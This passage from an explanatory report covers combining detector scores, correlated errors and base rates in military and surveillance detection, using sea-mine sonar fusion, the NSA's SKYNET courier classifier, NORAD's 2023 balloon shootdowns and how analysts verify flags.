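Reliability can also change with distance. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) describes a test at a marina in Cyprus, where researchers tracked an inflatable boat with a camera and lidar, which measures distance by laser. The lidar was more accurate close to shore, but the camera could follow the boat further out. Their tracker estimated which sensor would reduce uncertainty most and switched to it.

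### Putting scores on one scale

A yes-or-no vote discards information, because two detectors that score just below their thresholds produce the same votes as two that found nothing. Combining the scores preserves this difference, but the algorithms may use different scales, such as 0 to 1 for one and 0 to infinity for another.

Dobeck, in *Fusing outputs from multiple detection/classification schemes*, a US Navy patent granted in 2004, gives a solution for sonar software that hunts sea mines. For each algorithm, engineers find the score, T, above which it catches a fixed share of mines, such as 90%. They then convert every score so that T becomes 0.5. For an algorithm with no maximum score, a raw score P becomes:

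C = P ÷ (P + T)

If T is 20, a raw score of 60 becomes 0.75. A similar formula applies to algorithms whose scores have a maximum. If the maximum is 1 and T is 0.3, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.78, which is slightly stronger evidence of a mine than the first algorithm's 60.

This method needs examples of real mines. Developers who have no examples of their targets can measure how many standard deviations each score lies from that detector's own average. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (2026) allows the average to come from all past scores or only from recent ones. An average of recent scores adjusts to a new season, but after a week of unusual activity it also makes further unusual activity look normal.

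Software commonly combines the converted scores by taking their average or maximum, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory* (2021). Taking the maximum lets a single faulty detector raise a flag. Averaging can hide a strong signal, since three detectors scoring 1 and seven scoring 0 average only 0.3. The method in *How to spot outliers* (2026) uses a weighted average but issues its highest alert whenever at least three detectors score above their own top thresholds.

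### Merging duplicate flags

Before software can count votes, it must determine which flags refer to the same object. Dobeck's method groups detections that lie within a set distance of each other. If the distance is too short, the method splits one mine into two flags with one vote each. If it is too long, the method merges two mines into one flag or counts detections of a real mine as support for a false alarm nearby.

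Moving objects are harder to match because sensors report at different times. A ship travelling at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres in 30 seconds, so an old transponder report and a new radar contact can look like two ships. *NavEYE* (2026), a system that combines transponder, radar and camera data for surface vessels, first matches the infrequent transponder reports to the more frequent radar data. It then uses bearing and distance to match both to objects in the camera image.

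Extra sensors can make results worse if their detections do not line up. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran one object detector on five simulated car cameras mounted within 1.2 metres of each other. The centre camera alone scored 0.52 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Accepting detections from any of the five cameras lowered the score to 0.39, and requiring all five to agree lowered it to 0.31. The researchers scored every camera against the centre camera's view, and objects were often displaced or hidden in the other views.

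A single detection can also reach headquarters twice, for example directly from a patrol aircraft and again through a ship. If the software adds the radar's 4.50 twice, it will calculate that a real event is 8,100 times as likely as a harmless item to produce the pattern, when the correct figure is 90. Abdelkader and colleagues warn that several reports from one sensor are repeated decisions and should not count as additional sensors.

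### Gains in mine hunting

Some of the clearest published gains come from mine hunting, where rocks and debris on the seabed cause many false alarms. In *Data fusion of computer-aided detection/computer-aided classification algorithms for classification of mines* (2000), Huang, Ciany and colleagues ran three algorithms on the same sonar images from very shallow water and grouped detections that were close together. This cut false alarms to a quarter or less of what any one algorithm produced, and the system still classified most mines correctly.

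In *Processing string fusion approach investigation for automated sea mine classification*, Aridgides, Fernández and Dobeck (2003) combined four algorithms. The combination cut false alarms by up to a factor of eight compared with the best single algorithm and, on average, lost none of the mines that algorithm would have classified correctly. A rule that weighed the algorithms' confidence scores did better than k-of-n voting.

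These gains are large, but smaller than those from the two-of-three rule in the table above, which cut false alarms more than 30-fold and also raised recall. The comparison is rough because the real algorithms have different error rates from the hypothetical ones. Shared false alarms probably explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues assumed that false alarms fall at random places in the image, but a rock shaped like a mine may trigger false alarms from all three algorithms.

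### Detectors that fail together

Correlation measures how strongly the errors of two detectors go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. If each detector errs with probability p and the correlation is r, the definition of covariance used by Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, implies that both err with probability:

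P(both wrong) = p² + r p(1 − p)

Suppose the two detectors from the first example have a correlation of 0.6. They now both miss 6.4% of real events instead of 1%, so flagging when either fires gives 93.6% recall instead of 99%. The effect on false alarms is much larger. Each detector still falsely flags 100 of every 10,000 harmless items, but they now both flag about 60 of the same items instead of 1.

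Agreement between the detectors is therefore much weaker evidence. If they were independent, both would fire on 81% of real events and 0.01% of harmless items, a ratio of 8,100. With the correlation, both fire on 86.4% of real events and 0.6% of harmless items, a ratio of about 143. One detector alone gives a ratio of 90, so the second one's agreement adds very little.

Adding more detectors of the same kind provides little new information when their outputs are strongly correlated. Under a standard formula, n equally correlated detectors carry as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two. With a correlation of 0.6, five detectors are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that figure above about 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar limit for panels of language models that vote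 on the quality of answers.

The figure of 0.6 comes from experiments in which Gottschalk and colleagues trained neural networks to classify small images, varying the training data, network design and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.6. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate. The images were simple academic ones, so the correlation between military detectors' errors may be higher or lower.

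Nagao and Machida found the same pattern in simulated driving scenes. They counted every real object and every false detection, and calculated the share that at least one model got right. YOLOv8n alone scored 0.81. Adding the closely related YOLOv11n raised the score to 0.85, and adding FCOS, which has a different design, raised it to 0.92.

However, a voting rule cannot determine which model is right. With five different models, at least one was right 96% of the time, but the accuracy score was only 0.56 when at least half had to agree and 0.41 when all five had to. The best voting result in this test was 0.61, with four models, barely higher than the best single model's 0.59.

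If engineers know how the detectors' errors are correlated, they can build that into the fusion rule. The rule in *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) does this, and it detected signals significantly better than the Chair–Varshney rule when sensors were correlated. But estimating the correlation requires many examples of joint errors, which are scarce when real events are rare.

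### One camera or two kinds of sensor

Two algorithms that search the same video both fail if fog hides the road, but a radar can detect a truck through the fog. In clear weather, scrap metal beside the road may cause a false radar detection, but the camera can show that it is not a truck. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses this contrast to argue that some pairs of sensors make unrelated errors. Gottschalk and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea by giving each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than using different networks on the same image did, but the errors were still not independent.

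Alla, Yahia and Loscri (2025), in *TRIDENT*, measured the benefit of combining detectors in a system that finds small drones with a microphone, a camera and a radio receiver. The system adds up the three models' probabilities, using weights learned in training. When the researchers added heavy noise to all three sensors, the best single model, radio, was right 66.5% of the time, barely better than the 63.6% achieved by calling every sample a drone. The combined system was right 83.3% of the time. Its false-alarm rate was 3%, compared with 78% for radio alone, but it detected only 75% of the drones, compared with 92% for radio.

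On the original recordings, radio alone did slightly better than all three sensors together, at 98.4% against 96.9%. The test samples were quarter-second clips from only 33 recordings, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The heavy-noise figure is from the best of several combinations of models, so it is probably inflated. The sound model in that combination called every clip a drone when used alone, even without added noise. As a yes-or-no vote it would have had a weight of zero, so any contribution must have come from variation in its scores.

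Few datasets allow this kind of test, because it requires all the sensors to record the same events at the same time. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) reports results for separate radio and sound detectors but no accuracy for the combined system, because its developers trained the parts on unrelated recordings.

Even a radar and a camera can share a fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software delays and calibration errors can corrupt data before fusion while each sensor still appears healthy. If a drone's navigation system is wrong, for example, its radar and camera will give the same wrong location. An enemy can also deliberately cause errors in both, for instance with a decoy tank that looks real on camera and has enough metal to look real on radar.

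### Disagreement as a reason to flag

Analysts sometimes want to find a mismatch between two sensors. A radar contact without a transponder signal may be a boat whose crew has switched the transponder off, and a rule that requires both sensors to agree would discard it. *Multi-Modal Battlefield Anomaly Detection for AI-Enabled Situational Awareness* proposes applying the same idea to imagery and written intelligence. Its software would flag a place where reports describe routine conditions but images show unusual troop movements.

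Flags of this kind depend heavily on correctly matching data from different sources. If the software fails to connect a ship's 30-second-old transponder report with its current radar contact, it will show two ships, one apparently hiding its identity and the other invisible to radar, when there is only one ship and its crew is hiding nothing.

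## Why most flags for rare events are false

Combining detectors can reduce false alarms, but precision also depends on how common the event is. When nearly everything a detector examines is harmless, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce far more false flags than there are real events.

### From base rate to precision

In the earlier example, 4% of boats secretly passed cargo and 38% of flags were correct. If the navy moved the same detector to waters where such transfers are rarer, the detector would still flag 75% of the boats that pass cargo and 5% of the boats that do not.

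| Boats passing cargo, per 100,000 | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,800 | 38% |
| 400 | 300 | 4,980 | 5.7% |
| 40 | 30 | 4,998 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.06% |

Almost all the boats are harmless in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly changes. The number of hits falls tenfold from each row to the next, and precision eventually falls at the same rate.

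Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. Precision is the share of all items that are both real and flagged, divided by the share of all items that are flagged. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

precision = b r ÷ (b r + (1 − b) f)

For the second row, this is 0.003 ÷ (0.003 + 0.0498), or 5.7%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is real by r ÷ f, which is 15 for this detector. In the first row, the odds rise from 1:24 to 15:24. The two independent detectors described earlier multiply the odds by 8,100 when both flag an item. But if only one item in 100,000 is real, the chance that the flag is correct is still only 7.5%.

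Most flags will be correct only if the detector's false-positive rate is less than about its recall multiplied by the event's base rate. If an event occurs once in a million items, a detector with 50% recall must falsely flag fewer than about one harmless item in two million. Such a low rate would be hard to confirm, because developers would have to test about six million harmless items without a false alarm to be 95% confident of it.

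### SKYNET and 55 million phones

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this problem when it searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides on the project, dated June 2012 and leaked by Edward Snowden. The project covered about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

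The NSA's analysts began with seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities that they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They looked for other people who used phones similarly, rather than tracing calls outward from known suspects. They described each phone by 80 features of its calls and movements. For example, the couriers' phones connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistani phones.

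The first detector averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by its similarity to that average. At the threshold where it missed half the couriers, it falsely flagged 20% of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million phones across the whole collection.

They then tried a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts phones with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 30 towers in a week, and learns its questions from a random part of the training data. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

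To test the forest, the analysts trained it to distinguish six of the seven couriers from ordinary phones, then checked how it scored the seventh. They repeated this with each courier held out in turn. The ordinary phones were 100,000 chosen at random, and the analysts assumed that none belonged to a courier. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the false-alarm rate was 0.18%.

The analysts later added training examples from NSA intelligence reports. They searched one office's reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. This reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.008%, again with half the couriers missed.

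| Method | False-alarm rate at 50% recall | False flags among 55 million phones | Phones already under surveillance in top 100 | In top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Similarity to average courier | 20% | 11 million | not given | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest, more training data | 0.008% | 4,400 | 6 | 21 |

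Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers' phones were in the collection, so precision cannot be calculated from the slides. If there were 100, 50 of the first forest's 99,050 flags would be correct, a precision of 0.05%. For the second forest, 50 of 4,450 flags would be correct, or 1.1%. For half its flags to be correct, the second forest's false-alarm rate would have to fall by another factor of 88, to less than one in a million.

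The top of the ranking looks better. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones in the second version, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, about 33 times as many as chance would produce. The analysts thought this showed they were "on the right track". But the NSA monitors people for many reasons, and *The Intercept*'s reporters found that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 phones might have belonged to undiscovered couriers, lorry drivers or anyone else who travelled a lot.

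One measure, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse with the extra training data, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It averages 1 ÷ rank over the couriers, so it is high when they appear near the top of the list. If the analysts calculated it over the seven known couriers, the first figure could mean that one ranked second, another fifth and the other five far below. One or two easy cases can therefore produce a good average.

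### How much the test could prove

In 2016, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the NSA's test of SKYNET. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objection that there were very few known terrorists with whom to train and test the model. He added that the results would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the agency did not appear to have tested SKYNET on new data.

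The slides contradict that reading for the couriers, because the analysts held out each one in turn. The slides are less clear about whether the 100,000 ordinary phones were held out. If the forest was trained on the same phones it was tested on, it may have learned to recognise them individually, and the true false-alarm rate would be higher than 0.18%.

SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reports a narrower criticism from Ball, who called random forests a good algorithm but said the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. The wide uncertainty in the test results supports this criticism. If the forest found four of seven couriers, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 18% to 90%. The later false-alarm rate of 0.008% corresponds to only eight phones in 100,000, so the number of false flags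 in the full collection could plausibly range from 1,900 to 8,700.

The seven couriers may also have been too similar. One slide shows that when software grouped phones by behaviour, it mostly kept the al-Qaeda phones together. Holding out one courier would then test whether the forest can find someone whose habits resemble those of the other six. A courier who rarely travelled, or who left the phone at home, might score no higher than anyone else.

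The analysts also noted that their first detector did much worse when they compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the US or its close allies. Their assumption that the random phones were all harmless probably made little difference. With 100 couriers among 55 million phones, a random sample of 100,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including a courier's phone.

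### The journalist with a courier's travel pattern

The highest-scoring phone that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and notes that he "works for Al Jazeera". The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) reports that Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

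Zaidan's work offers an innocent explanation for the score. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and in 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice. A reporter who travels to meet militants and brings back their messages may well have phone records like a courier's. Letters from bin Laden's compound describe Zaidan as a journalist making a documentary, and bin Laden worried that the US might be tracking Zaidan without his knowledge.

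The al-Qaeda label probably did not come from SKYNET. Zaidan already had a number in the US government's database of suspected terrorists, which suggests an earlier file existed. The slides give no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it. Counting the flag as a success because Zaidan was on the watch list would mean checking one uncertain judgement against another. The count of phones already under surveillance has the same weakness.

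### Ranked leads or verdicts

Press coverage in 2016 suggested that the NSA's SKYNET algorithm might be choosing targets for drone strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes a reply in which Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether anyone had used SKYNET's output to make targeting decisions. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that such an algorithm was more likely to advise analysts, who would make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

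A second NSA presentation, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (The Intercept, 2015), supports the view that the scores were leads. It lists the courier models alongside other searches, including those for frequent SIM swapping and phones that only receive calls. A "human in the loop" was to evaluate and prioritise the resulting travel reports. Suggested checks included who else was near a suspected courier's meeting places and whether two phones regularly travelled together.

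The size of the list also makes it implausible that the agency treated every flag as a target. Popular Science put the number of people killed by US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below the 99,000 flags that the tested threshold would produce across the whole collection. The slides contain no evidence that the NSA ever acted on that many flags.

Analysts who look only at the top of a ranking still face the base-rate problem. If there were 100 couriers' phones and 50 scored above the second forest's threshold, the top 500 could include all 50 and still be 90% false. The slides, which label their results preliminary, do not show how many leads analysts opened or rejected, or whether any score contributed to an attack. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", although he was not describing SKYNET. Just Security concluded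 that commanders most likely used such analysis as one source among several, but that outsiders could not tell how much weight it carried.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A flag can be worth checking even if it is probably false. Let p be the probability that an item is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when:

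p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a courier is 999 times as bad as wasting half an hour of an analyst's time, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%. The second SKYNET forest's flags would then be worth checking on average, because 1.1% of them would be correct if there were 100 couriers. The first forest's flags would not, because only 0.05% would be correct. However, the highest-scoring flags in the first forest might easily pass 0.1%, and the weakest ones in the second might fall short.

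The rule requires a true probability, but a detector's score often isn't one. SKYNET's random forest trained on six couriers and 100,000 ordinary phones, or about one courier in 17,000. If the full collection contained 100 couriers, the real rate would be one in 550,000. Even scores perfectly calibrated on the training data would then imply odds 33 times too high for the full collection.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. Sending an analyst to look at a map takes some time, while a missile strike may kill a civilian. An item can therefore pass the threshold for review but fall far short of the threshold for attack, which the law of armed conflict does not define as a percentage. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but Just Security notes that many states have objected to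 a strict reading of that rule.

### When analysts run out of time

The cost rule works only if someone has time to open every flag that passes. Five analysts who each review flags for six hours a day, at half an hour per flag, can check 60 a day. They would need 74 days to check the 4,450 flags from the second forest, and many of the couriers would have changed phones by then.

The analysts do best if they sort the flags by probability and start at the top. In practice, the threshold is then the probability of the 60th flag. If that is 2%, analysts leave unopened a flag with a 1% chance of being a courier, even though it is ten times above the 0.1% threshold. The cost rule can include this by adding V, the value of the other work that a review displaces:

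p > (F + V) ÷ (F + M)

With F = 1 and M = 999, a 2% threshold implies that V is 19, so half an hour of an analyst's time, if spent on the next flag in the queue, is worth 19 times its value under the basic rule.

Raising the estimated harm of a miss doesn't help once the team is at full capacity. If commanders decide that missing a courier is twice as bad, the basic threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.05% and the queue gets longer, but the analysts still open the same 60 flags. They miss a courier whose phone is 61st in the queue, even though the detector flagged it. Lowering the threshold can even make matters worse, because long runs of false alarms make reviewers less attentive.

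When some reviews take longer than others, sorting by probability alone is a mistake. Suppose one flag has a 4% chance of being real and takes 40 minutes to check, while four others each have a 2% chance and take 10 minutes. An analyst who checks the four will find, on average, twice as many real events in the same time.

### Radar filters and the balloons of 2023

In February 2023, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the US and Canada run jointly, lowered a radar threshold under public scrutiny. General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, explained in the Department of Defense briefing transcript *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023) that its radars used "velocity gates" to filter out low-speed clutter. Operators could also filter echoes by altitude. Aircraft and missiles move fast enough to pass a velocity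 gate, but a balloon drifting with the wind may be too slow.

NORAD had missed several Chinese balloons before 2023. In another briefing, the Department of Defense's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023), a reporter asked about one balloon from early in the Biden administration and three from the Trump administration. VanHerck replied that NORAD "did not detect those threats" and called this a domain awareness gap. Intelligence agencies identified the balloons later by other means. A week after the briefing, White House spokesman John Kirby said that the previous administration had failed to detect China's balloon programme and that "we detected it". That was true of the intelligence agencies' later work, but by VanHerck's account NORAD had also missed a balloon under Biden.

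NORAD detected the large Chinese balloon that crossed North America at the start of February, and tracked it as it approached Alaska. A US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD then reviewed its radar data and adjusted the filters to show slower objects with weaker echoes. Lieutenant-General Pelletier of NORAD told Canadian MPs that this risked more false contacts from birds and windblown dust, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. He said the change probably enabled NORAD to detect the objects that followed.

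US fighters shot down three objects on consecutive days, over Alaska on 10 February, Canada on 11 February and Lake Huron on 12 February. US officials agreed that the change in radar filters at least partly explained the sudden increase in detections. VanHerck said operators were also on heightened alert. In The White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response* (2023), Biden said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky. None of these accounts gives the number of radar contacts before and after the filter change, so they do not show how much the false-alarm rate rose.

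The Lake Huron object was difficult to verify. NORAD first detected it over Canada on the afternoon of 11 February and sent F-15s to investigate as it crossed into US airspace. The fighters could not find it before dark, partly because they had no data link to the ground radars in that area. The radar operators then lost track of it. Hours later, they picked up an intermittent contact further east, which VanHerck thought was probably the same object. Even the pilots who got close could not describe it reliably, because it was small and almost stationary and they were flying past at hundreds of miles per hour.

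Kirby nevertheless said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) that officials had established before each shootdown that the object carried no people, sent no signals that the US could detect, and showed no signs of manoeuvring or propulsion. He said the objects were shot down because the government could not rule out surveillance, though it had no specific reason to suspect it, and because they were drifting at about 20,000 and 40,000 feet, where they could endanger airliners.

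Under the cost rule, being unable to rule out surveillance is a weak reason to shoot unless the consequences of a false alarm are negligible, because the same reason would justify shooting at almost any unidentified balloon. The consequences were not negligible over Lake Huron, where the operation required fighters, tankers and a radar aircraft, and the first missile missed and landed in the water, according to PBS's *1st missile strike at aerial object over Lake Huron missed, Milley says* (2023). The risk to airliners is a better reason, because a collision could be dangerous even if the balloon isn't used for surveillance.

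Four days after the last shootdown, Biden said intelligence agencies thought the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Video released in 2026 supports this for the Lake Huron object. The War Zone's *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s* (2026) describes the object as roughly spherical, with a line hanging below it, and reports that it burst like a balloon. The Aviationist's *Pentagon Finally Releases Footage Of Unidentified Object Shot Down By F-16* (2026) also concludes that it was probably a balloon, although officials had originally described it as octagonal. AARO, the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects, assesses that the footage probably came from an infrared sensor on a US military platform, but warns that many files in the same collection lack a substantiated chain of custody.

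NORAD's radars had therefore detected real objects, but later evidence suggests that none of the three was a military threat. Biden ordered an up-to-date inventory of unmanned objects above the US and sharper rules for deciding which objects required action. With a good inventory, NORAD could keep the wider filters and match many contacts to known balloons without sending a fighter. A hobbyist's unregistered balloon would still appear as an unknown object.

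## How analysts check a flag

An analyst at a desk usually has more resources than the pilots over Lake Huron did. The analyst can replay the recording, look up the weather and ask for another sensor, but these resources help only if the analyst uses them to test the flag.

### What counts as verification

A human check of a flag counts as verification only if the flag contains a claim that could be false, such as "eight trucks are at this warehouse, which is unusual", and the analyst checks it against evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false.

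Bayes' rule makes this second condition exact. Like a flag, a check multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a ratio, which is the probability of the check's result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the analyst would see the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Glancing at a flag has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a box marked "truck" appears on the screen for false alarms as well as for trucks. An analyst can test the flag by zooming in to look for wheels, but not by reading the label.

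Approval is permission to act on a flag or publish it. A supervisor can approve a report without opening the images, and a flag may be verified even if nobody acts on it. Interpretation is a judgement about what the verified facts mean, such as that the trucks are delivering weapons. Even a well-argued interpretation is worthless if the "trucks" are really tents. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, according to CSIS.

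The Maven Smart System draws yellow boxes around potential targets in live satellite or drone video. CSIS, which relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents, calls validating the targets' labels "quick and straightforward". CSIS does not describe any record of what a user examined before validating a label, so an outsider cannot tell from this account whether the user checked it carefully or only glanced at it.

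### Ranking and grouping the queue

Analysts need to group flags from the same object before sorting them by probability and checking time. Trackers often break one object's path into pieces, so a single bird can take up three places in the queue.

Analysts can also group flags by likely cause. In the earlier case of 50 ships sheltering from a storm, one weather report may explain nearly all the flags. Closing all 50 together saves hours, but it also closes the flag on any smuggler who used the storm as cover.

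How long to spend on each flag is a separate problem. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, treat an analyst as someone who gathers noisy evidence until a deadline and then picks the better-supported answer. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the probability of being right after t seconds is:

P(correct) = Φ(μ√t ÷ σ)

Here μ is the rate at which evidence builds up, σ is the amount of noise, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If an analyst is right 84% of the time after 16 seconds, the formula gives 69% after 4 seconds and 98% after 64. The last 48 seconds add only 14 percentage points, so they may be better used on other flags. The researchers' software would suggest a time for each flag by weighing the gain in accuracy against the delay to the rest of the queue.

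The formula assumes that evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate. That assumption fails if a roof hides a truck, because studying the same image for another minute gives the analyst no more evidence.

### The data behind the flag

Developers of OCEAN GUARD, a tool for finding anomalies at sea, interviewed the project's stakeholders about what investigators would need. According to *MLOps with Microservices* (2025), the requirements included a map of positions that investigators could filter by area and date, data from different sources, and each object's details and path. Investigators also needed to see why the tool had flagged something.

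Such an explanation helps the analyst decide what to check, such as the transponder record for "silent for nine hours" or past traffic for "unusual route." The explanation does not show that the flag is correct, because it can accurately describe how the software reached a wrong answer.

Analysts may find it harder to reach the original data as software adds more layers of summary. Batir also said that language models can process thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. To verify such a pattern, an analyst would need to open at least a sample of the images behind it, because a detector that repeatedly mistakes the same shed for a truck will also produce one.

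### Ordinary explanations

Analysts usually begin with common explanations that are easy to test, such as a sensor fault, the weather or known traffic. A US Air Force crew's sighting over the Middle East on 29 July 2025 shows how much these tests can achieve. The crew reported six small objects that changed direction quickly and together, and estimated their speed at 480 miles per hour. The Pentagon released the infrared video in September 2026 with much of the sensor data blacked out.

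Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2026), in *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video*, tested whether the objects were birds. Each object brightened and dimmed 7.1 to 7.9 times a second, which is within the range of birds' wingbeats. To check whether video compression could cause this, the researchers added dots of constant brightness to the video and compressed it in the same way. The dots' brightness varied by at most 1.7% at those frequencies, compared with 12–26% for the objects. The six objects also flickered out of step, whereas a fault in the video would have made them flicker together.

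The researchers explained the speed by parallax, the apparent movement of a nearby object against a distant background when the observer moves. The crew's report does not record a laser measurement of distance. Without one, the targeting system can only use the distance to the point where the line of sight meets the sea. If an aircraft at height H flies at speed v towards a motionless object at height h, that point moves at:

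apparent speed = v × h ÷ (H − h)

The researchers used an island in the opening seconds of the footage for scale and calculated that the object's apparent speed was 665 miles per hour. A motionless object at 78% of the aircraft's height would produce that figure, because it would appear to move at about 3.5 times the aircraft's own speed. A slow bird at 73–83% of the aircraft's height would also produce it.

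This is strong evidence for birds, but the distance is still inferred. The same path across the screen would fit an object up to 1.2 metres wide flying just above the sea at 665 miles per hour, although that object would also have to flicker like a bird. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say the blacked-out sensor and aircraft data could refute their explanation. Military analysts who have those data can test it better than outsiders can.

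### The history of the site

An analyst needs to know what normally happens in a place to judge whether an event there is unusual. Riveiro and Falkman (2014) studied how operators find anomalies at three maritime control centres, using interviews, observation and video recordings of real incidents. They recommended supporting operators' reasoning with data mining and visual displays.

Riveiro's thesis, *Visual analytics for maritime anomaly detection*, tested one such display. Participants who could see the software's model of normal traffic outperformed those who could not. Experts also thought the display might speed up reactions and increase trust in the system. However, greater trust helps only if the model is right. For example, a map of last summer's fishing grounds could mislead an operator in winter.

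The thesis also notes that maritime centres rarely used autonomous anomaly detection. In the Canadian defence report *Maritime Visual Analytics Prototype*, Lavigne (2014) similarly saw potential for visual tools at Canada's maritime operations centres. Both works are more than a decade old, so they are a better guide to how people reason than to current software.

Gaps in a site's history are easy to overlook. Suppose the records show no gatherings at the warehouse in the past 60 nights. If a sensor covered the site on all 60, and the nights are independent, the analyst can be 95% confident that gatherings happen on fewer than 5% of nights. If it covered only three, gatherings could happen on as many as 63% of nights. The analyst therefore needs records of both when sensors covered the site and what they found.

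### Sending another sensor

If the existing data cannot settle which explanation is right, the analyst can request new data. The most useful sensor is the one whose results would differ most between the explanations. A second infrared camera in the same position would add little to the bird video, but a laser range measurement could settle how fast the object was moving.

Some systems can re-task a sensor automatically. The Galileo Project at Harvard University searches for unexplained objects by watching the whole sky with wide-angle cameras. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes how a flag from the project's software can make another camera turn and zoom in. The close-up may show within seconds that the object is a bird, if the camera finds it in time.

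In the design by Srivastava and colleagues, the analyst's verdicts help steer a drone. The drone chooses its next region at random, in proportion to how likely each region is to contain an anomaly. If one region has an 84% chance of containing an anomaly and two others have a 50% chance each, the drone goes to the first 46% of the time and each of the others 27% of the time. So it keeps visiting the less suspicious regions, and an intruder cannot predict its route.

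The design treats each verdict as evidence that may be wrong. Suppose an analyst is right 84% of the time and twice reports an anomaly in the same region, with independent errors. The researchers start from a 50% probability that a region contains an anomaly, and the two verdicts raise it to 97%. But if only one region in 1,000 contains an anomaly, the same verdicts raise the probability to just 2.7%. If anomalies are that rare, software that starts from 50% would repeatedly send the drone back to regions that probably contain none.

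### Verdicts and probability terms

A useful record of a verdict includes what the analyst examined, what alternatives they considered, and when. "Confirmed" should apply to a specific claim. For example, an analyst may confirm that eight trucks were at the warehouse, reject the claim that this is unusual, and leave the question of the trucks' cargo unresolved.

US intelligence agencies use standard terms for probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for written analysis, defines these ranges:

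| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the earlier example of boats that secretly pass cargo, 38% of flags were correct before review, so an analyst would call it "unlikely" that a flagged boat had done so. Of the flags confirmed in review, 82% were correct, so the analyst would call it "very likely" for a boat with a confirmed flag.

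"Unresolved" means that the available evidence did not settle the question. It is not the same as "roughly even chance", because the probability may still be very low. For example, if there were 100 couriers and an analyst cannot resolve a flag from the second SKYNET forest, the chance that the phone belongs to a courier is still around 1%, or "almost no chance".

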